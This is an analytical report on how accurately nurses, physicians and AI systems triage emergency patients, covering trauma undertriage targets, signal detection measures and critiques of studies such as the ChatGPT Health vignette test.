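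Such plots favor AI because the human point is usually an average over many nurses, some more cautious than others, and the average of several points on a curve of this shape lies below the curve. For example, two nurses might both have the Kaiser odds ratio of 9.7 and see equal numbers of similar patients. One raises false alarms for 10% of non-emergencies and catches 52% of emergencies, while the other raises false alarms for 30% and catches 81%. Together they have a false-alarm rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 66%, but a single nurse of the same ability would catch 71% at that false-alarm rate. An AI whose curve passes just above the average may therefore be no better than either nurse.

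### How false alarms harm other patients

In a full department, false alarms make other patients wait longer, and Sax and colleagues cite evidence linking long waits to higher risks of death, hospital admission and return to hospital. They also found that the ESI identified only half of the patients with minor problems and few needs. Many of the rest probably took up space in the main department when a fast-track area would have served them better. Earlier studies found that efficiently separating these patients shortened visits without lowering the quality of care.

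Waiting times rise faster than the number of false alarms. In a hypothetical department with 200 patients a day, four of whom have an emergency, one team sees every flagged patient for an average of 20 minutes. The nurses would flag about 35 patients a day and the AI system 62. If patients arrive at random around the clock and treatment times vary widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 19 minutes for the nurses' flagged patients and about two hours for the AI system's. The system would catch roughly one more emergency every two days, but every emergency it caught would join the longer queue. A real department would call in more staff or let the sickest patients jump ahead, though both have drawbacks.

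The expected-cost formula doesn't account for this effect because it keeps F fixed. The hundredth false alarm of a busy day may do much more harm than the first. Sax and colleagues say that hospitals need better evidence on the harm from each kind of error before they can decide how many of each are acceptable.

### The targets in trauma care

Trauma care is unusual in having published limits for both errors. Ambulance crews decide whether to take an injured person to a trauma center, which is equipped for severe injuries, or to an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives targets of at most 5% undertriage and at most 35% overtriage. The targets allow more overtriage because seriously injured people are more likely to survive at a trauma center. In one study, seriously injured adults had 20% lower hospital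 mortality at top-level trauma centers than at ordinary hospitals.

The figures come from the American College of Surgeons, which verifies US trauma centers. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria*, a Swiss study, reports that the College accepted 30% to 50% overtriage in 2006 and lowered the range to 25% to 35% in 2014. Iowa HHS's *Level III Criteria Checklist* (2021) gives an "optimal goal of less than 5 percent undertriage". The College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires every trauma center to review how often it makes each error in deciding whether to call out the trauma team. When hospitals asked whether the old undertriage requirement still applied, the College replied in its *2022 Standards Q&A* that many earlier requirements had become audit filters, which pick out cases for review. The College released new standards in October 2026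 that take effect a year later.

Few trauma systems come close to the undertriage target. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found 14% to 34% undertriage and 12% to 31% overtriage. They also report that half of seriously injured older Americans receive treatment outside trauma centers. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports 24% undertriage in 2023, defined as the share of severely injured patients whom no trauma team met on arrival. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system, in which most hospitals have a role, meets the undertriage limits with acceptable overtriage.

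Whether a system meets the overtriage target can depend on the denominator. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, studied 281,268 injured adults in Ontario, of whom 28,494 had minor injuries and went first to a trauma center. They were 12.3% of all patients with minor injuries, well within the 35% limit, but 52.9% of all patients who went first to a trauma center, well over it. Undertriage was 63.5%. New guidelines in 2015 reduced undertriage by about 15% immediately, but it then rose by 2.4% a year.

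*Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool*, from England, interprets the targets as a sensitivity above 95% and a specificity above 65%. Meeting both requires an odds ratio of at least 35, compared with 9.7 for the Kaiser nurses. Trauma patients differ from emergency patients in general, but the gap shows how hard it is to meet both targets at once. If the odds ratio stays fixed, triagers with the Kaiser nurses' ratio could catch 95% of emergencies only by also flagging about two-thirds of the other patients.

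The same English study challenges the targets themselves, reporting that economic evaluations have consistently found that such sensitive triage is not cost-effective and that triage tools should put more weight on specificity. This is a dispute about M and F. The American targets prioritize avoiding deaths, while economic evaluations account for what else the same money could have done for patients.

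The Swiss study makes the choice concrete. At one trauma center, staff undertriaged 20% of severely injured patients, and overtriage was 76%. Had they applied the center's criteria exactly, undertriage would have been 4.6%, inside the American target, but overtriage would have risen to about 87%. The study also tried out changes to the criteria:

| Change to the criteria | Fewer overtriaged patients | More undertriaged patients | False alarms avoided per extra miss |
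|---|---|---|---|
| Stop calling the team just because someone was in a car or truck crash | 257 | 8 | 32 |
| Require much deeper loss of consciousness before calling the team | 28 | 9 | 3 |

A hospital that considers one missed severe injury as bad as ten false alarms should make the first change but not the second. If it considers a missed injury as bad as 50 false alarms, it should make neither change.

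### Ability and willingness to escalate

The Swiss staff missed patients they would have caught by applying their own criteria. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* found the same in Tromsø, where 63% of undertriaged patients had met at least one national criterion for calling the trauma team. Clinicians may miss an emergency because they cannot tell it from a minor problem, or because they recognize it but are reluctant to escalate. Undertriage and overtriage rates don't distinguish between these causes.

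Signal detection theory separates them. It assumes that a clinician perceives each patient as lying somewhere on a scale of severity and escalates the case above some personal threshold. Ability is how far apart the severe and minor cases lie on that scale. Deepika Mohan, a trauma surgeon and researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, and her colleagues calculate both from a physician's decisions:

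ability = ln(odds of escalating a severe case) − ln(odds of escalating a minor case)

threshold = −ln(odds of escalating a minor case)

Ability is thus the logarithm of the odds ratio used above. It is practically equal for the Kaiser nurses (2.27) and the invented AI system (2.23). The system's threshold is lower (0.85, compared with 1.61 for the nurses), so it escalates far more readily.

In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012) gave 30 written cases to emergency physicians at hospitals that were not major trauma centers. Half the cases met the College's guidelines for transfer to a trauma center. Among the 168 physicians who finished, the median undertriage rate was 80%, and only two met the College's targets for both undertriage and overtriage. The overtriage target at the time allowed half of all transferred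 patients to have minor injuries. The physicians were weak at telling which cases met the guidelines and also leaned toward not transferring, though they varied widely on both measures. Their training and experience did not predict how well they told the cases apart, but physicians at hospitals with no link to a trauma center had higher thresholds for transfer. More lectures on recognizing injuries might do little for a physician whose main problem is reluctance to transfer.

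The 80% figure overstates how often the physicians failed to recognize a severe injury. The study usually counted them as undertriaging because they ordered more scans before transferring the patient. For a patient who had seizures after a 15-foot fall, one physician planned to insert a breathing tube, scan the head and neck, and then transfer. The study scored that as a miss because the scan would delay the transfer.

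*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' decisions during a simulated shift on a computer with their real patient records. In the simulation, the physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. In a year of real practice, a typical physician transferred two of nine severely injured patients and 15 of 579 with minor injuries.

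The physicians undertriaged far less often in the simulation than at work. But they were at least as good at telling real patients apart, with a median ability of 2.44 at work and 1.9 in the simulation. The main change was in their threshold, which was 0.47 in the simulation and 3.38 at work. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the simulation may have removed some of the effort of arranging a transfer.

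The correlation between how readily physicians transferred patients in the simulation and at work was only 0.22, and the data were consistent with no correlation. Their ability to distinguish emergencies carried over somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.46, but only among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year. Both correlations are uncertain because only 38 physicians had usable records. Still, a test on simulated cases may give some indication of how well clinicians distinguish emergencies while misrepresenting how readily they escalate real cases. If an AI system misses fewer emergencies than clinicians on such a test, researchers need the false-alarm rates, and preferably the clinicians' decisions on real patients, to know whether the system recognizes emergencies better or only escalates more readily.

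## AI systems tested on written cases

Several research teams have given AI systems written cases like those nurses rated in the Swiss and Brazilian tests. In the best-known result, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot service for health questions, undertriaged 52% of emergencies. That test had no human score for comparison, although a few others did.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it from January 9 to 11 for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote each of 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's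 race and gender, and by including or omitting each of two remarks, one that played down the symptoms and one about an obstacle to getting care. They entered each of the resulting 960 prompts in a new conversation.

The prompts were in the first person, as if from a patient. They told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to reply with a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters:

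- A: fine to monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

If the chatbot would normally have asked a question first, it had to choose a letter anyway.

Three physicians on the research team independently used published guidelines to set the correct answers. Their agreement was very high (kappa 0.90), but one of them had compiled the guidelines that all three used. They gave 30 of the vignettes a single correct level and accepted either of two neighboring levels for the other 30. In 24 of the vignettes with two accepted levels, those levels were C and D. Appendicitis was one of these, so advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours counted as correct.

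On the vignettes with one correct level, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| B | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The 52% comes from the bottom row of the table. Undertriage among all 480 responses was 9.0%. The chatbot's confidence scores were of little use for spotting mistakes, averaging 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

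The team also checked whether a banner for a suicide crisis line appeared when the patient described suicidal thoughts. It appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. This is a serious fault, but it concerns a separate safety feature, and the 52% does not include it.

### Two illnesses behind the headline rate

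All 64 emergency responses came from two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by lack of insulin). After the paper's reviewers asked about the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook emergencies on January 27.

| Emergencies counted | Undertriaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 | 16% |
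| Both (the published rate) | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 | 0% |
| All six | 33 of 192 | 17% |

I would not use either 52% or 17% to estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in daily use, because both depend on which illnesses the team chose. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two rounds of testing. The number of responses makes the rate look more precise than it is. One reviewer pointed out that the variants made little difference to the chatbot's answers, so 16 variants of a case were not 16 separate tests.

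The asthma patient, aged 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was 93% to 94%, the heart rate was 102 and the breathing rate was 22. Both rates are above the limits at decision point D of the ESI, so a nurse using that scale would have had to consider level 2. ChatGPT Health's explanations often noted the warning signs, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C). Every undertriaged emergency received C. In the ketoacidosis case, some of the explanations accompanying that rating named the condition correctly.

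Another product did much better on the same 960 prompts. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. OpenEvidence undertriaged 12.5% of the emergencies, all of them in the versions without measurements. It also overtriaged 68% of the cases suitable for home care, about the same as ChatGPT Health, and declined to choose a level for 65 prompts. Two members of this team had also worked on the original study.

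### What happened when the answer format changed

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the rules of the test had caused some of the errors. ChatGPT Health was not available to them in Australia, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The researchers' first experiment used 17 of their own cases. For the asthma case, they kept the content the same and had the models either choose a letter or answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs when choosing a letter and in all 25 when answering freely. Gemini 3 Flash rose from six runs to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from none to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all 17 cases, models scored 70.1% with patient-style messages and free answers, compared with 63.6% under the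 original rules.

The second experiment was a closer replication, and that advantage did not reappear. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one variant of each of the 60 original vignettes through six models. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked every rewrite.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Undertriage on the four emergency vignettes |
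|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text scored slightly lower this time and did much worse on the emergencies, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation rescues triage performance. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 prompts and undertriaged one of the four emergency vignettes. The published 52% pools all 16 variants of those four vignettes, and the replication did not run the full set.

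The free-text emergency figures depend on how two language models converted the answers to letters. The models gave each answer the letter that fitted its main recommendation, and every emergency answer they scored as undertriage received C, "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The four-letter scale has nothing between C and "now", so the models gave this same-day advice a C. A patient who followed it might reach a hospital within the hour, or might misjudge the readings and wait until evening.

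About 60% of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model had not been given, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include scripted replies, which would show whether the models ask useful questions and act on the answers.

Their results show that the measured error rate changes with the format, but the advice itself may also have changed, because each format required a fresh response. Having to choose one letter, for example, may make a model recommend emergency care more readily. The team acknowledges that the design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

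A physician on the team also reviewed 24 answers, many of them chosen because the two judging models disagreed about them. For 15 contested answers, the physician was asked for the right level and chose one inside the accepted range only six times. The team had picked those 15 partly because the physician's first label fell outside the accepted range, so this result exaggerates how often physicians would reject the accepted ranges. More importantly, the physician did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department, and that case accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. But this is one physician's opinion against that of three who had worked from guidelines.

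Before the original study came out, reviewers had objected to making the models answer with a letter. In the published correspondence, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed choices make results reproducible and avoid subjective interpretation. They accepted that free answers might contain more hedged advice, and confirmed that they had tried only one prompt template. The replication supports their point about interpretation, since its two judging models disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to the rewritten cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues also argued that real messages are messier than vignettes, so 51.6% was probably a lower bound. The evidence is mixed. Putting the cases in a patient's words raised overall accuracy when the models answered with a letter, but slightly increased undertriage on the emergencies. Real patients also leave out details, which the rewrites kept.

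Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the format effect inside three small models whose workings researchers can inspect. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. While the model was processing the case, the classifier ranked an emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time in either format. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its answer letter, which suggests that the format acts mainly on the choice of answer. Free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and lowered it by 10 and 7 points in the other two, though the 7-point drop could be due to chance.

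### Missing the danger or setting the bar too high

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used the same vignettes to test whether AI models fail to recognize emergencies or demand too much certainty before recommending emergency care. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation.

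The two answers can be compared using the costs introduced earlier, M for a miss and F for a false alarm. If the patient has an emergency with probability *p*, staying home has an expected cost of *p* × M and going to the emergency department has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F. Going is better when

*p* > F ÷ (M + F)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should recommend emergency care whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should do so only when that chance is above 50%. A model that gives a patient a 30% chance of an emergency and still recommends an appointment is therefore acting as if a miss were less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

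ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of the non-emergencies. Other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies. All the models' probability estimates separated emergencies from non-emergencies well. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%.

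Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's undertriage came from the weight it gave to avoiding unnecessary visits. Their results show that this cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The main analysis also rests on the same two illnesses, so excellent separation there is weak evidence of how well other emergencies would be separated. OpenAI has not published the instructions that ChatGPT Health runs on, and the version in the original study is no longer available to test. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

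### Setting the 52% beside human error rates

The supplementary tables and reviewers' correspondence for the original study do not describe any clinicians taking the test. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which announced the results, does not give a human error rate either, so a reader who wants one has to take it from a different study.

ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies, so the human rate used for comparison should also be a rate among emergencies, not the 3.3% of all adult visits that nurses undertriaged at Kaiser. Kaiser's nurses gave 34% of critically ill patients level 3 or below, and the Swiss nurses gave those levels to somewhere between 25% and 54% of the emergencies in written cases. ChatGPT Health's rate is worse than the Kaiser rate and near the top of the Swiss range.

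The false-alarm rates allow a slightly better comparison with Kaiser. By the formula that Mohan and colleagues use for physicians, ChatGPT Health's ability to tell emergencies from other cases was

ln(0.484 ÷ 0.516) − ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 2.13

compared with 2.27 for the Kaiser nurses. Its threshold for escalating was higher, at about 2.20 compared with 1.61. If its ability stayed the same and it raised false alarms as often as the nurses did, it would catch about 63% of emergencies, close to their 66%. On these numbers, most of the gap comes from reluctance to escalate.

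Even this comparison is loose. Kaiser's figure covers every kind of critical illness, while ChatGPT Health's covers only two illnesses, neither with an obvious textbook presentation. With two different illnesses, the chatbot's rate could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 90%. Guidelines determined which vignettes were emergencies, whereas Kaiser's researchers identified critical illness from the treatment patients later received. The nurses could also see their patients and ask questions.

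A chatbot with the same miss rate as nurses could still do more harm per miss. A patient whom a nurse puts at level 3 is already in a hospital, where staff may notice if they get worse, but a patient whom a chatbot tells to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours may spend the night at home.

### Fifteen chatbots and 50 clinicians on psychiatric cases

A test of psychiatric triage comes closer to a direct comparison, because clinicians rated the same cases. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, had a language model write 112 vignettes, which a psychiatrist screened. The vignettes were split equally among four intended triage levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. A second language model rewrote each vignette as a long message from the patient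 or someone close to them, with all the facts needed for triage.

The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval, from 1.8% to 15.9%, is wide because every chatbot received the same 28 emergency vignettes. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed none, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B accounted for 14 of the 23 misses. In the most commonly missed case, a person with severe panic had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven chatbots responded that this could wait a day or two, typically citing the lack of a suicide plan or psychosis.

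Of 786 incorrect triage levels, 763 (97%) were too urgent. GPT-5.4 correctly rated all 28 emergencies, but it also rated 21 of the 28 cases at the next level down as emergencies. Overall accuracy was 53%, but only 20% for cases that needed assessment within a week.

Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes, with five to eight rating each one. A chatbot and a clinician chose the same level almost as often as two clinicians did (58.2% versus 63.1% of the time). Comparing individual raters with each other avoids the advantage that clinicians get when researchers score them against a panel they belong to.

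The 63.1% warrants caution because the clinicians read a short summary and spent less than two minutes on each case on average, whereas the chatbots read the long message. Also, only one clinician had psychiatry as a recorded specialty, and for 38 the specialty was unknown or too general to classify. Psychiatrists or emergency nurses with the full message might have agreed more often, which would widen the gap.

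Some of the chatbots' apparent excess caution also came from the vignettes' intended urgency levels. Clinicians clearly agreed on the urgency of 11 vignettes meant for assessment within a week, and they put five of those at 24 to 48 hours. Across all the vignettes where clinicians clearly agreed, using their level as the standard lowered the chatbots' overtriage from 36.1% to 23.1%, and emergency undertriage by that standard was 8.1%.

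Weilnhammer and colleagues do not report how often the clinicians missed emergencies. A vignette counted as a clear emergency if at least 75% of its raters chose immediate assessment, so up to a quarter could have chosen something less urgent. The clinicians' average miss rate on those cases was therefore between zero and 25%, and the chatbots' 8.1% could be better or worse.

The answer format made little difference here. When the chatbots gave one sentence of advice without seeing the four levels, they caught 96.2% of the emergencies, compared with 94.5% when they chose a level. One possible reason is the scoring. The model that judged these sentences had to classify them by the most urgent action they recommended, while the judges in the ChatGPT Health replication had to set contingency advice aside. An answer such as "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse"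 could score differently under the two rules.

### Two tests with a human score

At Vilnius University Hospital in Lithuania, 44 nurses and six emergency physicians used the Manchester system to triage written cases from 110 published case reports. Researchers gave the same cases to ChatGPT-3.5. The results appear in the European Emergency Medicine Congress' *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025).

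| | Accuracy | Sensitivity for urgent cases | Share of cases put in the most urgent category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 70.6% | 83.0% | 9% |
| Nurses | 65.5% | 73.8% | 9% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 50.4% | 58.3% | 29% |

ChatGPT-3.5 was nearly three years old when the researchers presented the results in September 2025, and OpenAI had replaced it several times. Although the title is in the present tense, readers can learn almost nothing about current systems from the comparison. The human scores are less outdated, and the nurses' accuracy falls between the 60% and 78% that nurses achieved in the Swiss and Brazilian written tests. The researchers plan to repeat the work with newer models.

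The announcement also reports that the AI was more accurate than the nurses on the most urgent cases (27.3% compared with 9.3%). Both figures are suspiciously close to the share of all cases that the AI and the nurses each put in that category. The AI used the category three times as often, so it would have identified more of the most urgent cases even if it had chosen at random.

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested their own AI system for telephone triage on 566 written notes of the kind a nurse makes during a call. Each case had one correct answer among 14 possible recommendations. GPT-5.2 on its own, with a low reasoning setting, was right 47% of the time and too cautious 44% of the time, which leaves about 9% undertriage. The developers' system was right 95% of the time. It used the same model only to answer the questions in a published nursing guideline, and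 a fixed rule turned the answers into a recommendation.

Five expert nurses were right on 94.4% of a selected set of 50 cases, and the system on 98%, a difference of about two cases. The set favoured both the system and the nurses. The guideline's publisher had written each case to test one question in the guideline, and the system worked through those same questions. The nurses had validated the cases themselves, so the set probably contained few whose answers they disputed. Their 94.4% is far above what nurses scored in the Swiss, Brazilian and Lithuanian tests, and probably reflects how clear the cases were as much as how well the nurses triage.

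## AI compared with clinicians on real patient data

Researchers can also test AI systems on the records of real patients whom clinicians have already triaged. In published studies, one language model matched the nurse's triage level for 57.5% of patients, while an AI agent for monitoring patients at home caught 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60.0% for clinicians. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what each study treated as the right answer and in what information the AI system and the clinicians had.

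### Equal information, time and patients

Researchers comparing the judgment of an AI system and clinicians need to give both the same patients, the same information and similar time. A nurse moved the 63-year-old woman with belly pain from ESI level 3 to level 2 because of her fast heart rate and breathing. An AI system that received only her description of the symptoms would assign her level 3. A study would count that as undertriage, even though the system had applied the scale correctly to the information it had. If vital signs determined the level for 10% of patients, a system that never received them could match the nurses on only about 90% of patients, however good its reasoning.

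The AI system can also have more information than the triage nurse had. Its input may include a physician's note written an hour after triage, which may record symptoms the nurse never heard about.

A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI system needs to know how well the system and the clinicians each perform under their normal working conditions. If the software can read ten years of records in a minute and a nurse cannot, the test should include that advantage. But the clinicians must also work as they normally do, with the patient in front of them. A study that gives the AI system its normal working conditions and the clinicians a reduced version of theirs doesn't answer the hospital's question, nor does it show which performs better when both have the same information.

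Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, gave GPT-4, triage nurses and a senior clinician the same data on 100 consecutive adults. GPT-4 tended to rate patients as more urgent, with a median triage level of 2 compared with 3 for the humans. Missing information cannot explain the difference, since they all had the same data.

In an early San Francisco study, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and a doctor the same text about pairs of emergency patients with different ESI levels and asked which patient was more urgent. This is an easier task than triage, and guessing would be right half the time. On 500 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded levels 88% of the time, and the doctor, who had two years of general training and was also the study's first author,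 agreed 86% of the time. The sample contained as many pairs from levels 1 and 5 as from levels 2 and 3. In a larger set of 10,000 pairs, GPT-4 was right on practically all of the level 1 and 5 pairs but only 75% of the level 2 and 3 pairs. Weighting the pairs by how often they would occur in practice lowered its overall accuracy from 89% to 83%.

GPT-4 and the doctor both worked from the text of emergency physicians' notes, without vital signs, and the physicians may have written those notes well after triage. The two can therefore be compared fairly with each other, but not with the nurses, whose triage levels served as the correct answers.

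### Matching the nurse's recorded level

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Duke University, tested two tools on 10,030 visits to a Boston hospital. The first was GPT-5.2 with written instructions. In the second, a statistical model chose the triage level from the patient's age, sex, main complaint, symptoms and history of two common illnesses. The study treated the level recorded by the triage nurse as correct.

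| | GPT-5.2 | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the nurse | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the nurse | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients given any lower level | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Level 1 patients given level 3 or below | 1.9% | 45.1% |

The statistical model's figures are probably too good, because the researchers tested it on the same 10,030 visits they had fitted it to. On visits held back from the fitting, it matched the nurse 39.6% of the time.

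GPT-5.2 undertriaged two-thirds of the level 1 patients, but it placed nearly all of these in level 2, which still counts as an emergency. Nurses often make this one-level error when their choices are judged against a standard they didn't set. In the Swiss written test they undertriaged 57.2% of level 1 cases, and at Kaiser they assigned a level less urgent than 1 to 60.9% of the patients who had a lifesaving measure within an hour. The choice between levels 1 and 2 depends on whether the patient needs an immediate intervention, which is easier to judge by looking at the patient. The Boston nurses could see their patients and had vital signs, while both tools worked without either.

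A 57.5% match with the nurses' triage levels is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.2 was right. Suppose the nurses chose the correct level for 75% of these patients. At best, all the matches were on patients the nurses got right, and GPT-5.2 was also right about every patient they got wrong, which would make its accuracy 57.5% + 25% = 82.5%, higher than theirs. At worst, it repeated all the nurses' mistakes, and its accuracy was only 57.5% − 25% = 32.5%. The recorded levels alone cannot narrow this range.

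Comparisons with nurses' triage decisions can show where a tool departs from local practice. GPT-5.2 chose a less urgent level than the nurse for 26.3% of patients with acute neurological complaints, twice its rate across all patients. A hospital would want physicians to review those cases before using the tool, regardless of whether the nurse or the model was right.

The choice of patients limits the result further. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, and only 43 of the 10,030 were at level 4 or 5. In the Porto Alegre audit, about a third of all visits were at those levels. The Boston test therefore gives almost no information about whether GPT-5.2 would rate minor problems as too urgent. Heerschap and colleagues also left out patients who had skipped normal triage because they needed immediate treatment, such as resuscitation.

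*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the ESI levels chosen by seven language models with those assigned by 25 emergency physicians at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The study covered 39,375 patients, whether or not the hospital admitted them. The best models chose the physician's level 61.7% of the time, with a weighted kappa of about 0.47. The paired nurses in Vancouver agreed with each other more often, on 74% of patients with a weighted kappa of 0.75, but they had listened to the same conversation at the same desk.

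### Grading by experts

An expert panel can overrule the nurse, so it can grade the nurse and the AI system by the same standard. KATE, an early system, was tested this way in 2021. The review *Applications of natural language processing at emergency department triage* reports the results for 729 visits on which three expert clinicians all agreed. The area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.85 for KATE and 0.75 for the nurses' original triage levels.

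Part of that gap may come from how performance was measured. A nurse assigns one level rather than a score that can be cut at many points, which usually lowers the area under the curve. A New York model for predicting hospital admission, described below, had an area of 0.89 across all its cutoffs but would have had about 0.80 if it had given yes-or-no answers at its main cutoff. The unanimity requirement also excluded patients whose urgency was disputed.

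*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) came closer to comparing AI and clinicians on equal information. For each of 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital, its system retrieved relevant parts of the local triage guidelines and similar patients from a database of 3,000 visits made the following year. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then used this material to choose one of five triage categories. Two senior nurses independently chose a category for each visit from the information recorded at triage, and a third settled their disagreements. None of the nurses saw the original category or what happened to the patient later.

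The system matched the experts' final answer for 80.2% of patients, compared with 54.2% for DeepSeek-V3 without the lookups. Most of the improvement came from less overtriage. The researchers also grouped the five categories into immediate, urgent and nonurgent. By that measure, overtriage fell from 68 patients to 30 and undertriage from four to three. The published rates imply that the remaining undertriage was more serious, though. The three patients whom the full system undertriaged belonged in the immediate group, while the four whom DeepSeek-V3 undertriaged on its own were urgent patients it classed as nonurgent.

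Wong and Wong describe the system as comparable to experts because its weighted kappa with the experts' final answer was 0.902, while the two senior nurses' kappa with each other was 0.887. These figures are not directly comparable, because a panel's final answer is easier to match than one nurse's, as in the earlier example of four equally accurate raters. A better human benchmark would be how well the nurses on duty matched the same final answers.

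### The Lille result

Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, reports a far larger advantage for AI. At a university hospital in Lille, France, the best of three AI systems chose the same triage level as a panel of senior physicians for 90.0% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the nurses, but there are strong reasons to doubt both figures.

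The AI system had trained on 526 of the study's 657 patients. It was right about all of those, but only about half of the 131 it had not seen. Lansiaux acknowledges that the system had memorized its training cases, but presents the 90.0% accuracy as its performance on unseen patients. That figure appears to cover the whole dataset, since 526 correct answers plus about 66 of the other 131 gives 592 of 657, or 90%. The reported sensitivity for the most urgent patients is also based on 90 people, the number of such patients in the whole dataset. The system's accuracy on new patients was therefore probably close to 50%.

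The nurses' figure also has problems. Their weighted kappa with the panel was 0.08, barely better than chance and far below that of trained nurses in other studies. The paper gives two conflicting counts of the patients whom the nurses placed more than one level away from the panel's choice, about half in one place and only 47 (7%) in another. It also gives exactly the same number of patients at each level for the nurses as for the panel, which would be very unlikely if the two had agreed on only 30% of patients. It seems more likely that the levels were recorded or coded wrongly than that the nurses triaged almost at random.

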